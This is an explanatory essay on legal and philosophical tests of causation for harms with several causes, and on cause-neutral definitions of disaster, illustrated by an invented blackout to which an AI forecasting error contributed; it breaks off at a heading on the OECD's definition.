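# Defining AI incidents and catastrophes when a harm has several causes

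## Harms with several causes, and how law tests for a cause

A multi-causal harm is a harm to which two or more causes contributed, whether natural events, human acts or AI systems. Courts have argued over such harms for more than a century, mostly in disputes about accidents, diseases and insurance. These harms now matter in practice for AI governance because legislators and international bodies define events such as a "serious incident", a "critical safety incident" or a "catastrophic risk", and attach duties to report, investigate or prevent them. Many of these definitions connect the AI to the harm with phrases such as "directly or indirectly leads to" or "materially contribute". The connection is clear when an AI system did all the damage by itself, but much less clear when the system made a mistake on a very hot day, the equipment was badly maintained, and a human operator might have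 noticed the mistake.

Take an invented blackout. A heatwave (H) drives up demand for electricity. The AI system that the grid operator uses to forecast demand predicts too little of it (A), so the operator schedules too few power stations. On the same day a line fails because a maintenance crew skipped an inspection (M). The power goes off across a region and 60 people die. No real investigator could know how many people would have died had the day gone differently, but in an invented case the numbers come free:

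| What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Heatwave only | 10 |
| AI error only | 0 |
| Maintenance lapse only | 0 |
| Heatwave and AI error | 30 |
| Heatwave and maintenance lapse | 20 |
| AI error and maintenance lapse | 0 |
| All three | 60 |

Nobody dies without the heatwave, because in mild weather the operator has enough spare capacity to cope with both the bad forecast and the failed line. The heatwave alone kills 10 people. The other 50 deaths result from the heatwave combined with the bad forecast, the failed line, or both.

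In a much harder version of the grid example, the operator buys forecasts from two suppliers and plans to the lower figure. Both suppliers' systems make the same error (A1 and A2), the schedule falls short, and 60 people die. Either error alone would have been enough to produce the same shortfall and the same number of deaths.

### Four jobs for a definition

A legislature may want a definition to cover this blackout for any of four purposes. The first is to decide which events count, since whoever keeps a register of AI incidents has to decide whether to include the blackout. The second is to trigger a report. The operator's duty officer has to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to notify a regulator, when she knows that the power is off and people are dying but knows nothing about the forecast. The third is to guide an investigation by settling which contributions the investigators must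 look for and when they may stop looking. The fourth is to support liability, so that a court can decide whether the firm that supplied the forecasting system owes the families anything.

These jobs differ most in the evidence available to the people doing them. A court can hear experts for months and end up with a rough approximation of the table above, while the duty officer has nothing like it. So a causal test that works well in a courtroom may be unusable as a reporting trigger (the condition that starts a duty to report), and a loose test that suits a register may be unfair as a ground for damages. Knowing what evidence each test needs helps in deciding whether a legislator should write it into a definition.

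### How causes combine

Much of the disagreement between tests arises because causes combine in different ways. The UK Supreme Court described most of these combinations in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), using examples from older cases.

- Causes are joint when the harm needed all of them: an employee left untested equipment running overnight, the equipment was defective, and the factory burned down, which would not have happened with sound equipment or with the power switched off.
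- Causes are overdetermined when each was enough without the other, as when two separate fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed.
- Causes are sequential when one follows another on the way to the harm: a submarine torpedoed a ship, the crew got her to an exposed harbour, and after three days among wind and waves she sank.
- Causes are cumulative when many contributions add up, as when a number of factories discharge waste into the same river.

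The first form of the grid example is a joint case, at least for the full toll of 60, which required all three causes. The two-supplier variant has the same structure but includes an overdetermined pair of causes.

When causes occur in sequence, there may be an intervening act, a later act by a person or another system that comes between the first cause and the harm. The ship's owners were insured against perils of the sea but not against acts of war, so it mattered whether the torpedo or the weather had sunk her. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the torpedo had. The Supreme Court later said that the judges had to decide whether anything after the explosion was abnormal enough to break the connection, and that human actions generally do not break it unless they are wholly unreasonable or erratic. A control-room engineer who accepts a low forecast without checking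 it has done nothing erratic. If the same reasoning applied to AI as well as insurance, his acceptance would not break the connection between the forecast and the blackout.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) traces the idea to Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents also relies on a but-for test.

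In the blackout, the heatwave, the AI error and the maintenance lapse are all but-for causes, because the table shows fewer deaths when any one of them is removed and the other two remain. Without the heatwave, the error and the lapse kill nobody, so removing the heatwave saves 60 lives. Without the error, the heatwave and the lapse kill 20, so removing the error saves 40. Without the lapse, the heatwave and the error kill 30, so removing the lapse saves 30.

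Those savings add up to 130 lives, although only 60 people died, because the sum counts some deaths more than once. On the simplest reading of the table, the heatwave alone kills 10 people, 20 more die only if the AI error also occurs, 10 more die only if the lapse also occurs, and the last 20 die only if all three coincide. Each of those last 20 deaths has three but-for causes, so the sum counts it three times. It counts each of the 30 deaths that needed two causes twice, and each of the 10 that needed only the heatwave once, which makes 60 plus 60 plus 10. The figures measure how many lives would have been saved without each cause, but they are not shares of the harm, which need another method to calculate.

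In the two-supplier variant, the test gives the wrong result. Without the first supplier's error, the second supplier's low forecast still sets the schedule, and 60 people die. Without the second supplier's error, 60 people die because of the first supplier's forecast. Neither error passes the test, although removing both would save 40 lives. The first error fails only because the second AI system was also faulty. The heatwave and the maintenance lapse still pass, because removing them would save 60 and 30 lives respectively. An investigator who trusted the test would therefore attribute the blackout to hot weather and poor maintenance, and conclude that neither AI failure mattered.

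Removing both errors together fixes the but-for test in this case, but the test has no rule for which causes to group. The heatwave and the colour of the control-room carpet would also pass as a pair, because the harm would not have happened without the heatwave.

### The NESS test

The NESS test was a response to this failure. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Richard Wright, an American law professor, proposed the test in 1985, building on a largely identical one by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré and on the work of the philosopher J.L. Mackie. Someone applying the but-for test starts with the whole situation and looks for what was necessary in it. The NESS test instead subordinates necessity to sufficiency, according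 to *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022). Someone applying it first finds a set of things that happened and would have been enough for the harm, then checks whether the set would still have been enough without one of them.

In the variant, the heatwave, the first supplier's error and the lapse all happened, and together they form a set that is sufficient for 60 deaths. Without the first supplier's error, the other two are sufficient for only 20. The error is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, which makes it a cause. The second supplier's error is outside this set, so it cannot mask the first. A matching set, with the second supplier's error in place of the first, makes that error a cause too. The heatwave and the lapse belong to both sets and are also causes, so the test gives the result most people would want.

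One consequence is easy to miss. The answer depends on what exactly counts as the harm, and legal definitions often fix that with a threshold. Go back to the blackout with a single supplier and let the harm be "at least so many deaths":

| Harm defined as | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 deaths | Heatwave | Heatwave |
| At least 15 deaths | Heatwave | Heatwave, AI error, lapse |
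| At least 25 deaths | Heatwave, AI error | Heatwave, AI error |
| At least 50 deaths | Heatwave, AI error, lapse | Heatwave, AI error, lapse |

With a threshold of 5 deaths, the heatwave is enough on its own, so the AI error is not a cause on either test. At 15, the outcome is overdetermined. The heatwave alone does not pass the threshold, but it does when combined with either the AI error (30 deaths) or the maintenance lapse (20), so removing just one of them still leaves more than 15 deaths. Both are therefore causes under the NESS test but not under the but-for test. At 25, the heatwave passes the threshold only when combined with the AI error, so the lapse is not a cause on either test. A drafter who sets a death threshold is therefore also deciding, probably without meaning to, which contributions count as causes.

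Scholars have received the test well. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, a close examination of causal sufficiency, judged Wright's work the most successful and influential in the area and thought that no critic had undermined its central argument. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the analysis and that courts that know of it increasingly do too, though he is not a neutral judge of how his own work has been received.

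Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". In an example that Wright also discussed, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can act. David's shot killed her, but the test seems to count Claire's poisoning as a cause too, because the poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for Pamela's death, and the poisoning looks like a necessary element of that set. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern does not see how that helps, because a person who drinks the poisoned tea ends up dead whether or not that condition is met. It is also unclear where the list of conditions stops, since the set might also have to include Pamela's lack of natural immunity.

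The same thing could happen to the grid operator. Suppose the planner read the first supplier's forecast, fixed the schedule, and never opened the second supplier's forecast, which was equally wrong. Philosophers call this preemption, because one potential cause takes effect before another can. Only the first supplier's error affected the schedule. Under the but-for test, that error still would not count as a cause, since the planner would otherwise have used the other bad forecast. A careless application of the NESS test would count the unopened forecast as a cause too. To get the right answer, someone has to include in the set of conditions the fact that the planner used a given forecast, and that fact comes from the operator's records rather than from a theory of causation.

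### Material contribution and substantial factor

Judges mostly ruled on such harms without waiting for philosophers to agree on what counts as a cause. The leading British case is the House of Lords' *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956). John Wardlaw worked for eight years as a steel dresser in a foundry in Leith and contracted pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from breathing silica dust. The dust came from pneumatic hammers and swing grinders. The foundry had broken no duty over the hammer dust, because nobody at the time knew how to stop it. But it had let the grinders' extraction pipes get blocked, in breach of regulations from 1925. Wardlaw could not show that he would have stayed healthy if he had breathed only the hammer dust.

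Wardlaw won. Lord Reid held that a claimant must prove that the fault "caused or materially contributed to" the injury. The disease came from all the dust that Wardlaw had inhaled, and no one could attribute it wholly to one source, so the case depended on whether the grinders' contribution was material. Lord Reid treated that as a matter of degree, and his only firm rule was that a negligible contribution does not count. In *McGhee v National Coal Board*, a later House of Lords decision, a judge said that the grinder dust was not sufficient in itself to cause the disease, but that Wardlaw had still succeeded because it contributed materially.

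For decades it was unclear whether the *Bonnington* rule covered indivisible injuries, which do not come in degrees. Pneumoconiosis, by contrast, gets worse with more dust, so a court can at least imagine dividing it between sources. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), the Court of Appeal faced an indivisible injury, Parkinson's disease, in a worker exposed for years to an industrial solvent. The court complained that the case law was "bedevilled by apparent inconsistency and imprecision at the highest level". According to Crown Office Chambers, in *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023), the court decided that the rule applies to indivisible injuries, so a wrongdoer who made a material contribution to one can be liable for all of it, even if the injury might have happened anyway. But the claimant first has to prove generic causation, meaning that the agent can cause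 this kind of harm at all. Holmes lost on the facts because the science of what causes Parkinson's disease is too unsettled.

A judge who applied this test to the two-supplier variant would very likely find that both errors contributed materially, because both forecasts went to the same planner for the same decision and neither error was negligible. But the test does not strictly imply that finding. Lord Reid was deciding a cumulative case, in which both kinds of dust were in Wardlaw's lungs. When a planner takes the lower of two identical wrong numbers, it is harder to say what each number physically added. The test sets how large a contribution must be but leaves what counts as a contribution to intuition.

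American courts reached a similar result in cases about fires. In *Anderson v Minneapolis, St Paul & Sault Ste Marie Railway* (1920), in Minnesota, a fire the railway was responsible for may have merged with others before it destroyed the plaintiff's property. The court allowed a jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US law and strongly influence judges, turned this into the substantial factor test in its First and Second Restatements of Torts. Under that test, conduct is a legal cause of harm if it was a substantial factor in bringing the harm about. In the variant, each supplier's error would have been enough to cause the full disaster, so a jury would have little trouble finding each one substantial.

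Critics of the American "substantial factor" test object that it combines the question of whether the conduct contributed to the harm with the question of whether the defendant should be liable for that kind of contribution. If a jury finds that the forecast was "not a substantial factor", it may mean that the forecast had no effect, or that it had some effect but the operator should be liable instead. This may be tolerable for a court that needs one verdict, but an investigator who wants to know what happened needs to separate the two questions. The Third Restatement abandoned the phrase "substantial factor".

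### Structural models

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern define causes inside an explicit model of the situation. A modeller lists the variables that matter, writes an equation for how each one depends on the others, and then sets one variable directly to see how the rest change. Halpern's running example is a forest fire with two possible causes, a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the fire's value is the higher of their two values. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, its value is the lower of the two.

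In the variant of the grid example, let F be 1 if the operator's planning figure is too low. The operator plans to the lower forecast, so F equals the higher of A1 and A2. The number of deaths D then depends on H, F and M as in the table of deaths, with F in place of A.

In the 2005 version of the definition, which is the one Halpern sets out, three conditions have to hold:

1. The cause and the effect both actually happened.
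2. There is some setting of the other variables, a contingency, under which changing the suspected cause changes the effect. With the cause back at its actual value, the effect must follow again under that contingency, including when variables on the path between them take the values that they had in reality.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. This keeps out combinations such as dropping a match and sneezing.

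The first supplier's error is a cause under this definition. Both errors happened and D was 60. Consider the contingency in which the second supplier got its forecast right, so that A2 is 0. D is then 20 if A1 is also 0, because the planning figure is correct, and 60 if A1 is 1. By symmetry, the second supplier's error is also a cause. The heatwave and the lapse qualify as causes without any contingency, as they did under the but-for test. The definition amounts to a but-for test that can also be applied in nearby situations, and most of its complexity lies in the limits on which situations are allowed.

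Those limits deal with preemption. In the standard story, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle had hers missed. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both throws are causes. Adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle rules out his throw, which would count as a cause only if the bottle shattered when Suzy didn't throw and Billy's rock didn't hit. If the planner never opened the second forecast, the grid model similarly needs a variable for whether that forecast was used.

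The framework also allows for degrees of responsibility, which Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed calculating as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on that cause alone. A voter in an 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that vote decided the outcome. Each winning voter in a 6–5 election has a responsibility of 1. In the variant, each supplier gets 1/2, and the heatwave and the lapse get 1 each. These numbers sum to 3, so they are not shares of the harm either.

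Researchers mostly agree about the examples but disagree about how to define causation. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) regards the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential accounts of causation, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them, several by Pearl and Halpern themselves. One of the twelve candidate definitions he compares is equivalent to the most recent Halpern–Pearl definition.

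For someone drafting a legal definition, the more useful lesson is that Halpern's verdicts hold only relative to a model, and his definition contains no rule for choosing one. A factor cannot be a cause if the model has no variable for it, or if the modeller treats it as exogenous, meaning part of the given background. Halpern suggests understanding the lawyer's distinction between causes and mere conditions in this second way. In an ordinary forest fire, for example, lightning is a cause and oxygen is a condition. In the heatwave case, an engineer at the grid operator may well take the weather as given, since nobody there controls it, and then the blackout has two causes, one of them an AI system. A meteorologist would give the heatwave a variable and might take the state of the lines as given. Both can apply the definition correctly and list different causes. Halpern counts this as an advantage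 because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better, but it may make it harder for a regulator to compare incident reports from forty firms.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) presents actual causation as a retrospective notion, in which we judge whether one thing caused another given all the information relevant to the scenario. The duty officer does not have all that information on the day of the blackout, and may not have it for a year.

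### FCA v Arch: two hundred thousand causes

The COVID-19 pandemic led to a real case with far more causes than any of the textbook examples. In March 2020 the UK government ordered businesses to close. Many were insured against interruption following an occurrence of a notifiable disease within a set distance of their premises, usually 25 miles. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, brought a test case against eight insurers to establish whether such policies covered the closures.

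The insurers relied mainly on the but-for test. The government had acted on information about all the cases of Covid-19 in the country, and the UK Supreme Court accepted that it would probably have closed any one restaurant even if the 25 miles around it had been free of the virus. But a circle of that radius covers nearly 2,000 square miles, and about 20 such circles cover England. If the insurers' argument were applied to each circle in turn, it would follow that the virus in no part of England caused the closure of England.

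The judges kept the but-for test, which they thought gives the right answer in the vast majority of cases, in law and in ordinary life. But they thought it sometimes excludes real causes, and they cited two hunters who shoot the same hiker at the same instant, and a board of directors that votes unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. Their best example, adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, has 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 could have done it. No single push was necessary or sufficient, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's push destroyed the bus. The court held that each individual case of Covid-19 was a separate and equally effective cause of the government's measures, so a policyholder only had to show that the government acted in response to cases that included at least one within the radius.

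The insurers' fallback argument was that, if single cases were too small to judge one by one, the court should weigh all the insured cases, inside the 25-mile circle, against all the uninsured cases outside it. The uninsured cases would always have outweighed the insured ones. The judges' first objection was practical. The policies did not set what proportion would be enough, whether half, 40% or 30%, and the loss was indivisible, so the answer had to be all or nothing. Their deeper objection was that weighing lets an unrelated fact remove the cover. A few more infections 40 miles away would defeat a claim although nothing had changed within the 25 miles. A similar problem arises in the grid example. If a definition covers only events in which the AI was the main cause, a hotter day can turn an AI incident into a natural disaster even though the AI error is just as bad.

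Under the same judgment, an insurer pays for a loss with two effective causes if the policy covers one and doesn't mention the other, but generally not if the policy expressly excludes the other. Legislators similarly have to choose whether to leave natural causes unmentioned or expressly exclude them. The judges also noted that the phrase "directly or indirectly caused by" sometimes indicates a looser causal connection than usual, but added that such nuances rarely decide cases.

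The ruling is narrow by its own terms. The court described its conclusion as one about the legal effect of these insurance contracts, and reached it by working out what the parties to a modestly priced policy for small businesses must have intended, without judging fault. A court deciding whether a forecasting firm should pay damages for 60 deaths has no such contract to interpret and must consider fault. But the first court's refusal to treat the but-for test as a minimum that every cause must meet does carry over to such a case.

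### Too many causes

The usual objection to any test weaker than but-for is that it counts too many things as causes. The but-for test already has this problem. If a ship sinks with her cargo, the loss would not have occurred but for the decision to build the ship, or the buyer's decision to order the goods. The Supreme Court thought these countless false positives were a worse defect than the occasional missed cause. A test that also admits causes that were neither necessary nor sufficient makes the list longer still, and might include a teaspoon of water as a cause of the flood it joined.

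Wright argues that even a trivial contribution to a harm is a cause of it. If a million people each added a teaspoonful of water and together caused a flood, denying that any teaspoonful contributed would leave the flood without a cause. He argues that people resist this conclusion because they are thinking about responsibility. He agrees that a trivial contributor should escape liability, but for reasons of policy rather than because the water did nothing. The Supreme Court did not fully accept his view. It said that whether one of very many events is a cause has no general answer, because it depends on why the question is being asked.

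Wright's view is the better account of floods. The court's position is more useful for writing a definition, because someone who asks about a blackout may be keeping a register, filing a report, running an investigation or suing. Suppose that a data centre serving AI models drew a little power from the same grid on the day of the heatwave, and that many such loads together brought the system down. The data centre's part in the blackout is then much like one person's part in the bus example. On Wright's view the data centre is a cause, but few people would want every chatbot provider in the region to file an incident report for that reason.

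Degrees of responsibility do little to filter out such cases. Halpern points out that if two voters can split their blocks of votes, a voter with one vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 even when the other has 1,000, because one change in how the other splits their votes can make the single vote decisive. He discusses weighting the variables to correct for this, but someone then has to choose the weights.

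In practice, trivial causes are kept out by a word like "material" or "substantial" and a person who decides what it means in each case. How serious that person's mistakes are depends on what the decision is used for. A few trivial entries make a register slightly worse, but after *Holmes*, a court that sets the bar for "material" too low could make one firm pay in full for an indivisible injury to which it contributed very little.

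## Definitions of disaster that do not depend on the cause

Drafters can keep officials from arguing over what is "material" by leaving causes out of the definition, as disaster lawyers have done for decades. Such an origin-neutral definition identifies an event by its effects, whether its cause was natural, accidental or deliberate.

"Neutral" can mean three things here, and a definition may have one of them without the others. Take a flood below a dam.

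- A definition is neutral between natural and human causes if the flood counts both when heavy rain fills the valley and when an engineer opens the wrong gate.
- It is neutral between accident and intent if the flood counts whether the engineer opened the gate by mistake or on purpose.
- It is neutral about which of several causes mattered most if a flood from rain and an open gate together counts, and nobody has to work out which of them supplied more of the water.

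A law on man-made disasters might cover mistakes and sabotage but not storms, while a law on civil emergencies might cover storms and mistakes but leave sabotage to the police. Laws like these are hard to apply when a harm has several causes. For example, if a law covers only natural disasters, someone has to decide whether a flood caused equally by rain and an open gate counts as natural. The obvious way to decide is to look for the main cause, but the UK Supreme Court refused to do that kind of weighing in the Covid-19 insurance case.

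### Six definitions compared

Most of the best-known definitions come from texts about relief. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines "disaster" in a terminology that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2017. The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, wrote the *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016), which set out what states owe to people in a disaster and to each other. The *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources*, a 1998 treaty, is meant to get communications equipment to disaster areas quickly. The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's binding rules on the international spread of disease. The Stafford Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the US President send federal aid to the states.

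| Text | Term | Words about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| UNDRR | Disaster | "due to hazardous events interacting with conditions of exposure, vulnerability and capacity" |
| International Law Commission | Disaster | None: "a calamitous event or series of events" |
| Tampere Convention | Disaster | "whether caused by accident, nature or human activity" |
| International Health Regulations | Disease | "irrespective of origin or source" |
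| Stafford Act | Major disaster | "any natural catastrophe" or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion" |
| Stafford Act | Emergency | None: "any occasion or instance" |

The Tampere Convention lists "accident" and "human activity" separately, which makes sense only if human activity includes things people do on purpose. Its wording therefore covers natural and human causes, whether accidental or deliberate, without ranking them. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) used almost the same formula in its 2007 guidelines on disaster relief, but added the words "but excluding armed conflict" (recorded in United Nations, 2008). UNDRR also leaves armed conflict out of its definition of a hazard, and the International Law Commission did not regard armed conflict in itself as a disaster. Definitions that include deliberate harm therefore usually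 still exclude war. The Commission's reason was that international humanitarian law already regulates armed conflict. The exclusion has little to do with effects, since a shelled city and a city after an earthquake may need much the same help. If an earthquake hits a country at war, the Commission's draft articles still apply wherever humanitarian law does not govern the response.

In its commentary, the Commission explained why it set no limit on a disaster's origin. Disasters often arise from "complex sets of causes" that mix natural elements with human contributions, and it thought that sorting them into natural and man-made ones would be "artificial and difficult to sustain in practice". This argument is specifically about harms with several causes. The Commission doubted that anyone could sort the disasters that fall between clear cases such as an earthquake and a factory explosion.

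The Commission kept two causal requirements, but both concern the event's effects. First, the event must result in widespread loss of life, great human suffering, mass displacement, or large-scale material or environmental damage. Second, that outcome must seriously disrupt the functioning of society. An earthquake in the middle of the ocean that harms nobody does not meet the first requirement, and an event that destroys a lot of property but leaves society working does not meet the second. An official can therefore apply the definition without knowing what caused the event.

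The texts differ on what the disaster is. Under the Tampere Convention, it is the disruption. The Commission considered this approach but went back to an older one, in which the disaster is the event that causes the disruption, because it wanted a more precise definition for a legal instrument. That choice creates a small problem when a harm has several causes, because someone has to say which event was the disaster. The words "or series of events" help, since officials can treat a storm and the dam failure that follows it as one series. Under the Tampere wording, officials can start from the disruption and do not have to pick an event.

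Governments may soon settle this wording in a treaty. According to the United Nations, states will meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027 to negotiate it. McAdam (2026) reports that some states and the IFRC want to replace the definition of disaster in the Commission's draft articles with UNDRR's. She supports the change, but points out that it would remove the draft's only reference to mass displacement. The definition would still not depend on the cause, because UNDRR's covers both natural and human-made hazardous events.

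UNDRR's definition goes furthest in treating disasters as multi-causal. A hazardous event leads to a disaster only by interacting with exposure (who and what is in the way), vulnerability (how easily they come to harm) and capacity (how well they can cope). However, UNDRR's definition of "hazard" still involves ranking causes. Hazards may be natural, anthropogenic or "socionatural", and an anthropogenic hazard is one that human activities and choices induce "entirely or predominantly". Anyone who classifies a hazard with both natural and human causes has to decide whether the human causes predominate or whether to call it socionatural. Even purely natural hazards can be hard to classify. UNDRR finds tsunamis difficult to categorise because undersea earthquakes trigger them but the danger reaches the coast as water. While the UN was still working on this terminology, the Inter-Agency Coordination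 Group on Industrial and Chemical Accidents, in *Alternative Classification Schemes for Man-Made Hazards* (2016), listed the treatment of triggering and cascading events among the main problems in designing a classification.

The International Health Regulations are the clearest example of why it is useful for a definition not to distinguish accident from intent. They define disease as an illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that presents or could present significant harm to humans. The definition covers illness caused by a virus from a bat, a laboratory leak or a deliberate release. A health ministry can therefore treat an outbreak as falling under the Regulations without admitting to a leak or accusing anyone of an attack.

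### The Stafford Act's partial neutrality

The Stafford Act defines a major disaster as either a "natural catastrophe", such as a hurricane, earthquake, snowstorm or drought, or a fire, flood or explosion "regardless of cause". A gas explosion can therefore qualify whether a pipe corroded or somebody planted a bomb, provided that the President finds the damage severe enough. On a plain reading, a cloud of poisonous gas that drifts from a factory over a town without catching fire fits neither category, even if it kills as many people as an explosion would.

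Before 1988, the definition of a major disaster listed natural events, fires and explosions and ended with "or other catastrophe", so a poisonous cloud had a good chance of qualifying. Congress removed that ending, which made the definition depend more on the cause. The same amendment made the definition of "emergency", the lesser category, independent of the cause by replacing a similar list with "any occasion or instance" in which the President decides that states need federal help.

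According to *Stafford Act*, a page by FEMA, the US emergency management agency, the aid available for an emergency is more limited than for a major disaster. A governor whose state has suffered a large harm of mixed origin therefore has a financial incentive to describe it as natural, so that it is more likely to qualify for the fuller aid. The Act's part on emergency preparedness creates no such incentive, because it covers hazards that result either from a natural disaster or from "an accidental or man-caused event" (42 U.S.C. § 5195a).

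### All hazards, or four kinds of emergency

Planners who take an all-hazards approach prepare for disasters whatever their cause. The Sendai Framework, the UN's 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk, calls for this approach across natural and human-made hazards, and the European Union wrote it into two directives in 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires governments to assess the risks to essential services such as energy and water, including accidents, natural disasters, public health emergencies and hostile acts such as terrorism. The NIS2 Directive requires firms in important sectors to base their cybersecurity measures on "an all-hazards approach" that also protects the physical surroundings of their systems, so a firm has to consider a flood in its server room as well as a hacker.

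Under both the all-hazards approach and an effects-only definition, no cause disqualifies an event, but only the all-hazards approach produces a record of causes. A relief official working under the Tampere Convention can ignore the causes, while a planner working under either directive has to list them as completely as possible and may not omit one because of its category.

Other definitions of disaster specify a cause. CIPedia's *Disaster*, a wiki entry that collects official definitions, quotes one from the Council of Europe that defines a disaster as the impact of a natural event on a vulnerable community. It also quotes the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, which defines a disaster as any situation with a severe actual or possible impact on people, the environment or property. A flood from a broken dam could qualify under the EU's definition but might not under the Council of Europe's.

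China's Emergency Response Law, passed in 2007 and revised in 2024, sorts emergencies into four kinds: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social security" incidents (threats to public order and safety). Like the neutral definitions, it also tests effects, because an event counts only if it happens suddenly, causes or threatens serious harm to society and requires an emergency response. The category then affects the official response. The law grades the first three kinds by severity in four levels, and it lists separate measures for social security incidents, in which the police have a leading part. Officials can therefore tell early who is in charge, as long as the emergency has one obvious origin.

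These definitions classify the blackout in the grid example differently. Under the Tampere Convention it is a disaster, because it seriously disrupts society and threatens lives across a region. It is also a disaster under UNDRR's definition, which covers each cause: the heatwave is a hydrometeorological hazard, the grid failure is a technological hazard, and the skipped inspection is a weakness in the system's capacity. The bad forecast could count as either a hazard or a weakness in capacity. The Commission's definition is harder to meet, since 60 deaths may not be a "widespread" loss of life, although a long power cut in extreme heat could well amount to great human suffering. Under the Stafford Act, the President could declare an emergency without looking into the cause. To declare a major disaster, he would have to call the blackout a natural catastrophe, but heat is not among the Act's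 examples, and 50 of the 60 deaths also required a bad forecast or a failed line. Chinese officials would have to classify the blackout as either a natural disaster or an accident. If the forecast had been right, and the heatwave and the failed line had blacked out the region and killed 20 people, the Tampere Convention would apply in the same way. The classification would not show that AI contributed to one blackout but not the other.

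### The argument for neutrality

The argument for leaving causes out of the definition of a disaster has three premises. The help that people need depends on the effects of a disaster rather than its causes. Officials do not know the causes when they have to act. And if money or powers depend on a label such as "natural", the people who stand to gain or lose will fight over the label. If all three are true, a definition used to start a response should depend on effects alone.

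The relief people need depends mostly on a disaster's effects rather than its cause. A family without power in a heatwave needs water and a cool room, whether a storm or a software error caused the outage. The cause does sometimes matter, since rescuers need different equipment after a radiation leak than after a flood, and police have to consider a second bomb after a bombing. These differences affect who should be sent, but they hardly justify refusing to call the event a disaster.

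Prevention, however, depends on causes. In the grid example, better forecasts would prevent some of the deaths, line inspections would prevent others, and heat warnings might save people whom neither would help. A definition that treats all blackouts alike does not help an engineer decide where to start. Aronsson-Storrier and da Costa (2017), in *Regulating Disasters*, point to separate treaties on nuclear accidents, oil pollution and major industrial accidents, which states concluded to prevent disasters and provide accountability for them. States probably would not have needed separate treaties if one cause-neutral category had been enough.

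Disaster agencies take a reasonable approach, keeping the top category neutral about cause and listing the causes beneath it. According to the *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profile* (2025), by UNDRR and the International Science Council, there was no comprehensive guidance in 2015 on which hazards decision-makers should consider, and organisations used different terms for them. UNDRR now refers to a catalogue of 302 defined hazards. An official can declare a disaster without consulting the catalogue, and an engineer can use it afterwards. The objection about prevention therefore applies to a neutral definition used alone, but not to one paired with a proper list of causes.

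The cause of a disaster is often unknown at first. To the duty officer in the grid example, a cyberattack, a broken line and a bad forecast may look the same. If her duty to act depended on the cause, she would have to guess or wait.

One objection to these definitions is that agencies have separate mandates. An energy regulator cannot arrest a saboteur, and the police cannot order a grid operator to change its forecasting. If nobody makes an early guess about the cause, each agency may assume that another is in charge. China's four categories are one solution. But an agency's mandate often depends on something visible at once, such as a power station, a hospital or an aircraft. The energy regulator can take charge of the blackout before the cause is known, and bring in the police if evidence of an attack turns up. The EU's two directives work roughly this way. They divide physical resilience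 from cybersecurity but require the authorities on both sides to cooperate and exchange information. The objection is strongest when no agency has a mandate for the cause. If none is responsible for AI, for example, the regulator may find enough in the lines and the weather to explain the blackout, and never investigate the forecast.

The premise about disputes has good evidence beyond the gap between the two levels of aid in the Stafford Act. Even the Tampere Convention is less neutral about payment. States that send equipment may charge for it, and in deciding whether to do so they must consider the nature of the disaster and its place of origin. Many specialists also reject the word "natural". PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* says that disasters are not natural and result from human choices. Aronsson-Storrier, in *Beyond early warning systems*, holds that there is no such thing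 as a natural disaster and that disasters are largely social productions. On that view, a definition that separated natural from man-made disasters would classify almost none as natural.

She still thinks causes matter, arguing that once people accept that society produces disasters, they have a reason to investigate how. Calling a disaster "natural" can end an inquiry too soon, because nobody is to blame for the weather. A neutral label leaves the question of cause open but doesn't require anyone to investigate it.

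For AI governance, the most serious of the three objections is that a neutral term records nothing about AI. Suppose that a ministry keeps a register of disasters with the date, the place, the number of deaths and the cost of the damage. The register would include the blackout but not the forecast. Five years later, nobody could use it to find out whether forecasting systems fail more often in extreme heat, or whether the same supplier's system was in use in three other blackouts. The families and the supplier would still dispute the cause in court. A neutral term is valuable because it keeps that dispute out of the way while people need help, but it also leaves out the information that an AI regulator wants.

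### The OECD's "AI disaster"

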